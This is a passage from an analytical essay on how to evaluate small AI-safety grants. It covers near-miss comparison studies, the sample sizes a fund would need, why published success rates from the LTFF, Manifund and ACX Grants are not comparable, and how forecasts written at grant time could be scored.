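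Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) doubt this. They repeated both studies with almost 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Narrow losers who applied again did have more citations in the years between their two applications, but the advantage disappeared when the analysis included those who never reapplied. They suggest that rejected scientists tend to reapply only when their work is going well, so those who do are unusually successful. Removing the weakest winners doesn't fully correct for that.

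The same mistake would be easy to make in AI safety. Someone who interviewed established researchers about their early rejections would meet only those who had kept going, and might conclude that rejection is good for people.

Traag and colleagues also show how much the result can change when winners are compared with near-misses. Among all applicants, 26 per cent of those who won an early-career grant later won a bigger one, against 15 per cent of those who did not. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Most of the 11-point gap arose because the winners were stronger applicants to begin with. The remaining difference is much smaller than the one in the Dutch study, and there is roughly a 9 per cent chance that it doesn't exist. The six funders also tracked people only within their own programmes, so a rejected applicant who found money elsewhere was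 counted as unsuccessful.

None of this applies directly to a $40,000 stipend, because the science grants were larger and the applicants already had research careers. Rejection might matter more to someone who hasn't yet worked in AI safety, or it might matter less, because there are many other ways to enter the field.

### Whether a small fund could do it

The main obstacle is sample size. If the true rates are 60 and 45 per cent, as in the invented example, a study of each size would typically give the following range for the effect of a grant.

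| People in each group | Likely range for the effect, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | −10 to +40 |
| 100 | +1 to +29 |
| 170 | +4 to +26 |
| 400 | +8 to +22 |

A fund could not tell whether its grants helped by comparing groups of 30 people. It would need about 170 in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. Over the roughly two years for which its managers published application numbers, the LTFF approved 422 grants and did not approve about 1,280 applications. Only some of these applications were for upskilling, and only some of the unsuccessful ones were close to being funded. A study of all the fund's years might just be big enough, but a one-year study would be too small. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes, which would give a more precise average but hide the differences between them.

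A fund also needs to know which applicants narrowly missed funding. The LTFF rated applications numerically and raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money became scarce. By its own ratings, 28 per cent of its grants from earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. Applicants with similar ratings a few months later presumably got nothing, which makes them a natural comparison group. But the collapse of FTX hit other funders at the same time, so the later applicants had fewer alternatives, and the comparison might make the grants look more valuable than they were.

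Manifund's regrantors have no common ranking, and they often approach people who never applied. MATS has plenty of scores, but they don't determine who gets in. In summer 2026, it had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places. For applicants interested in experimental research, a composite score determined who could apply to individual mentors, who then ranked the applicants. If only one in ten of the people just above the score cutoff got a place, a 15-point effect on participants would appear as a 1.5-point difference between people just above and just below the cutoff. The mentors' waiting lists would be a better source of people who narrowly missed a place.

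A lottery would give the cleanest answer: a fund with ten nearly equal applicants and money for five could draw lots and follow all ten. Kidd objected that mentors at MATS are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that useful results would take 6 to 18 months when the field may have only a few years. The first objection usually doesn't apply to upskilling grants, which rarely involve a mentor, but the delay would be the same. Studying old applications avoids both problems, since the years have already passed.

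Consent is more awkward, because people applied to get money, not to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters thinks a programme should either ask past applicants for permission or document a legitimate interest in using their data, and should replace names with codes before analysing it. But rejected applicants who have left the field are probably the least likely to give permission, and losing them would make the near-misses look more successful than they were. For future rounds, she suggests adding a consent box to the application form. People would then decide before they knew the outcome, so the funded and rejected groups should agree at similar rates.

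Much of the follow-up data could come from public pages such as LinkedIn, but a grant may itself make someone more visible online, so whoever records the outcomes should not know who was funded. A fund should also publish its plan before looking at the data. As one commenter pointed out, a programme could easily run the analysis privately and share it only if the results were flattering.

After a funding round for career programmes in general, Coefficient Giving was considering a project to set common standards for tracking outcomes. ML4Good published its own impact assessment because of the audit, and it plans to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

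## Why the reported success rates cannot be compared

The reviews of small grants also lack a common standard. Seven give an overall verdict on a funder or its grants, and each uses a different method.

| Review | Who judged | Grants covered | Yardstick | Time since the grants | Missing outcomes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sempere, 2021 | An outsider | Two full rounds, minus five conflicts of interest | What the fund had hoped for | 2 to 2½ years | 6 of 23 | "30 to 40%" successful |
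| Astral Codex Ten, 2022 | The grantees | The whole first round | Their own expectations | 1 year | 7 of 40 without a rating | Average of 6.5, where 5 is as expected |
| Giving What We Can, 2023 | Outside researchers | None; they examined how the LTFF makes decisions | Quality of the process | Does not apply | Does not apply | Recommended to donors |
| Bergal, 2023 | The LTFF's departing chair | Those that stood out to her | "Great", undefined | Varied | Not reported | Seven grantees named |
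| Richardson, 2025 | Manifund's staff | Six examples | Fit with regranting | 2 to 20 months | None, but three grants were very new | Three good fits, three poor |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | The funder, mostly from grantees' reports | Two full rounds | None fixed | 1 or 3 years | 17 of 73 sent nothing | A list of achievements |
| Manifund, 2026 | Manifund's staff, helped by an AI | The best of 331 | Later growth, funding or use | 2 to 3 years | Not reported | Six hits |

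Only Sempere's review and the 2022 ACX updates contain grades for most of a complete set of grants, and both compare results with expectations. Among the graded grants, 11 of the 17 LTFF grants in Sempere's review (65 per cent) and 28 of the 33 ACX projects (85 per cent) did at least as well as expected. These rates don't show that Scott Alexander picks better projects than the LTFF's managers did, because the ACX grantees graded themselves, after one year instead of two, against expectations that only they knew. If each of them rated their progress one point too high, the true ACX rate would be 73 per cent. If each rated it two points too high, the true rate would be 55 per cent, which is lower than the LTFF's. Even without any inflation, a gap of 20 percentage points between groups this small could be due to chance.

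Manifund's two reviews differ even more, although they cover the same programme. The first rated three out of six grants as good, and the second, a year later, rated six out of six as good. The rate rose because Manifund had stopped including grants it wanted to criticise.

The date of a review also affects the reported success rate, because some grantees stop replying. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 40 projects in Alexander's first group were successes after one year and still were after three, but that all the grantees reported at one year and 13 didn't at three. If the silent grantees had succeeded at the same rate as the others, a reviewer who counted silence as failure would report a success rate of 60 per cent after one year and about 40 per cent after three.

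### Testing the hits-based defence

A funder can answer that hits-based giving should produce a low success rate. EA Funds tells donors this before they give, and adds that disagreeing might be a good reason not to give to its new fund. The argument is sound, though limited, because a fund that looks for rare successes will have many failures.

Donors can't tell from a low success rate whether a fund is taking risks for a few large successes or choosing badly, because both kinds of fund will have many failures. To tell them apart, somebody has to count the large successes. A commenter on *Review of past grants* asked for this, pointing out that hits-based giving makes sense only if a fund does have a hit every now and then. In the same discussion, Habryka said he had wasted many years of engineering work at his own organisation, but thought his successes far outweighed the losses. A fund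 would be right to make the same kind of argument if it gave donors the figures to check it.

Counting very large successes doesn't work well in a small portfolio. If one grant in 100 is a very large success, the chance that a portfolio of 23 grants contains none is 79 per cent (0.99²³). For a fund with twice that success rate, the chance is still 63 per cent.

| Number of grants | Expected hits at 1 in 100 | Chance of no hits | Expected hits at 2 in 100 | Chance of no hits |
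| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 (Sempere's review) | 0.2 | 79% | 0.5 | 63% |
| 73 (two rounds of ACX Grants) | 0.7 | 48% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 331 (Manifund's regrants) | 3.3 | 4% | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 820 (the LTFF's grants) | 8.2 | under 0.1% | 16.4 | under 0.1% |

A donor might think a fund is equally likely to average one hit per 100 grants or two. If the donor then learns that none of the fund's 23 grants was a hit, the donor should raise the probability of the lower rate only slightly, from 50 to 56 per cent.

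The LTFF's 820 grants would be more informative, since the worse kind of fund would average about 8 hits and the better kind about 16. A donor who took 12 or more hits to mean the better kind would still be wrong about one time in eight or nine. The real uncertainty would be larger, because reviewers would miss some hits and disagree about what counts as one, and because the fund's chance of finding a hit must have changed as managers came and went.

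A count of hits is much better at detecting a very bad fund. If only one grant in 1,000 were a hit, 820 grants would produce fewer than one hit on average, so finding eight would practically rule out a rate that low. The LTFF made enough grants for this test, but it closed without publishing a count.

Hits may also be more common than one in 100. In the venture capital figures that Chris Dixon reported, about 6 per cent of investments produced most of the returns. At that rate, a review of 23 grants would find at least one hit about three times in four. A looser definition of a hit lets a reviewer count some sooner, but each one then makes up for less of the failure.

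The same arithmetic applies to individual grantmakers. Manifund suggests that donors consider who has made the best returns on past grants. Its dashboard lists 22 regrantors, who made an average of about 15 grants each. If they were all equally skilled and each grant had a one-in-100 chance of being a hit, each regrantor would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one hit, and about three of the 22 would have one through luck alone. A regrantor who was twice as good would have a 26 per cent chance, so a donor who gives a bigger budget to everyone with a hit would be rewarding a lot of luck along with some skill.

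### When funders judge themselves

Funders often review their grants while asking for money. Both of Manifund's reviews came with an appeal to donors. Bergal's farewell post had a donation link near the top. EA Funds called the LTFF "highly impactful" in the post used to raise money for its successor. Alexander planned to show his 2025 results to ACX Grants' funders before the next round, though he also wanted the experienced investors among them to tell him whether they had got good value.

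Even an honest list of successes doesn't show how often a funder's grants succeed. Manifund could have listed six successes even if only 2 per cent of its 331 regrants had gone well.

Funders and grantees also know each other, and a reviewer from the same circles may find it hard to call a friend's project a failure. Manifund reports that many of its 2025 regrantors, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, started out as its grantees. The former LTFF manager who criticised the fund's reliance on personal networks decided not to return to it, partly because of scepticism about moving money mostly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision".

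Self-evaluations rarely count harm, although grantmakers think grants can cause it. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, someone from the fund said it scored each grant from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact. Caleb Parikh wrote in the comments on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some people seemed "pretty negative" to others, particularly more experienced managers. Yet none of the seven reviews has a grade for a grant that made things worse. Sempere's lowest grade was "not successful", and the ACX ratings measured only progress. Richardson and Alexander both discussed possible harms, but neither tried to subtract them from the benefits.

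Leaving out harm can greatly overstate how much good a hits-based fund has done. Suppose one of a fund's 100 grants does 100 units of good, three do 20 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. The fund has done a net 40 units of good, but a reviewer who treats the three harmful grants as ordinary failures will credit it with 100.

Insiders do have advantages as reviewers, because they know about unpublished work, abandoned plans and how hard people tried. The Long-Term Future Fund read progress reports and experimented with office hours, which some grantees used to give updates and get feedback. Parikh wrote in the fund's closing announcement that it had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the sort of work it funded. Such people can often tell whether a research result matters when a general evaluator can't. Sempere knew he lacked this inside information and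 was less certain of his conclusions because of it.

Evaluation also takes time away from grantmaking, and when Bergal stepped down, applicants had already waited an average of 54 days for a decision. But outside reviews can save fund managers time. Some of the LTFF's managers told Sempere that the private evaluations he had written were at least somewhat useful.

### Forecasts written down in advance

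If grantmakers write down their expectations when they make a grant, a later reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct them, as Sempere had to, and the grantmakers can't quietly lower them after a disappointing result. A useful forecast names an event, a date and a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will release a working tool within a year.

Open Philanthropy's staff have made such forecasts for years, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported their accuracy. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts across all the areas Open Philanthropy funded. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

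Prieto used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50 per cent.

The staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events they thought 60 per cent likely happened roughly 60 per cent of the time. The clearest exception was events they thought at least 90 per cent likely, of which only slightly more than half happened, though there were only eight of these forecasts. The staff were much worse at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't, scoring 0.037 on a measure of this ability that runs from 0 to 0.25. One explanation offered inside Open Philanthropy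 was that staff wrote most forecasts in seconds or minutes, without researching them.

These results are still self-evaluation, because the person who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true. The 602 forecasts that were due but had no true-or-false verdict may also differ from the rest, for example because staff often left forecasts unscored until a grant came up for renewal. Some forecasts were about Open Philanthropy's own opinions, such as an 80 per cent chance that it would want to renew a grant, and these can come true even if the grant achieved nothing.

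GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise in global health. Its researchers made 660 forecasts about grants between 2021 and 2023, and 198 of those forecasts had results. Events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they forecast, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For instance, forecasts between 10 and 20 per cent averaged 17 per cent, but 25 per cent of those events happened. Both the researchers and the organisations they funded tended to expect events to happen sooner than they did.

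GiveWell also found that it could not score some forecasts about its own future analyses because it had not done those analyses in time. In 2022 it gave a 60 per cent chance that its April 2023 estimate would show a water programme meeting a certain standard of cost-effectiveness, but there was too little new data to update the estimate by then. GiveWell publishes its forecasts with its grants and has put some on Metaculus, where outsiders can make their own. Readers can therefore see whether the people who chose a grant predicted its results better than outsiders did, which they cannot learn from Open Philanthropy's average score.

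None of the reviews of the LTFF, Manifund or ACX Grants includes forecast scores like these. Writing the forecasts would have taken little time. Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups contain between three and eight forecasts each. At two minutes per forecast, the LTFF's managers could have written three for each of their 820 grants in about 82 hours, spread over nine years. Checking the results would have taken longer, but they would have found many of the answers in grantees' progress reports.

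At least one person at the LTFF was keen to try quick forecasts for perhaps half of its grants. The scores from −5 to +5 are less precise than forecasts, but a reviewer could check whether grants with high scores turned out better. The person who described the scores also wanted to use old grants to test the LTFF's general policy of favouring one manager's enthusiasm over agreement among its managers.

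A grantmaker can get an excellent forecasting score by predicting only easy things, such as that a workshop will take place. Someone who wants a grant approved also has a reason to forecast a high probability of success. Forecasts of very rare successes are hard to check because it takes hundreds of grants to tell a one per cent chance from a two per cent chance.

### Samples, blind ratings and fixed dates

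A random sample would stop funders from choosing which grants to show, and even 30 grants would give a rough rate of ordinary success and failure. But a sample that small would probably miss the biggest successes. If eight of the LTFF's 820 grants were very large successes, the sample would include none of them about three-quarters of the time. A reviewer should therefore also ask funders, grantees and researchers to nominate the biggest successes and the most harmful grants, and report those separately from the sample.

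An organiser could mix grants from the LTFF, Manifund and ACX Grants, remove the funders' names, and have the same raters grade every project from a description of its purpose and results. This would apply one standard to all three funders, which no published review has done. Raters who didn't know who made a grant also couldn't favour a particular fund or friend. In a field this small, they would recognise some projects anyway, so the organiser could ask them to say when they did and check whether they had graded those projects more generously.

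Following up at fixed times, such as two and five years after each grant, would keep funders from reviewing a project when it looks best. Timing made a large difference to Manifund's estimate for Timaeus, which was about nine times higher after the Resolution grant than the same method would have produced at the end of 2025. A fixed date would also have prevented the review of *AI Frontiers* two weeks after its launch. Grantees would know from the start when to expect a follow-up request, so funders might lose touch with fewer of them.

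Reviewers could start with the simpler question of whether there is evidence that each project was carried out. A commenter in the video-game discussion gave this as an example of an extremely cursory outside review that would still help. It would not measure a project's value, but different reviewers would usually agree on the answer. Manifund's dashboard already lists every regrant with the regrantor's reasoning, so an outsider could review a random sample without asking permission.
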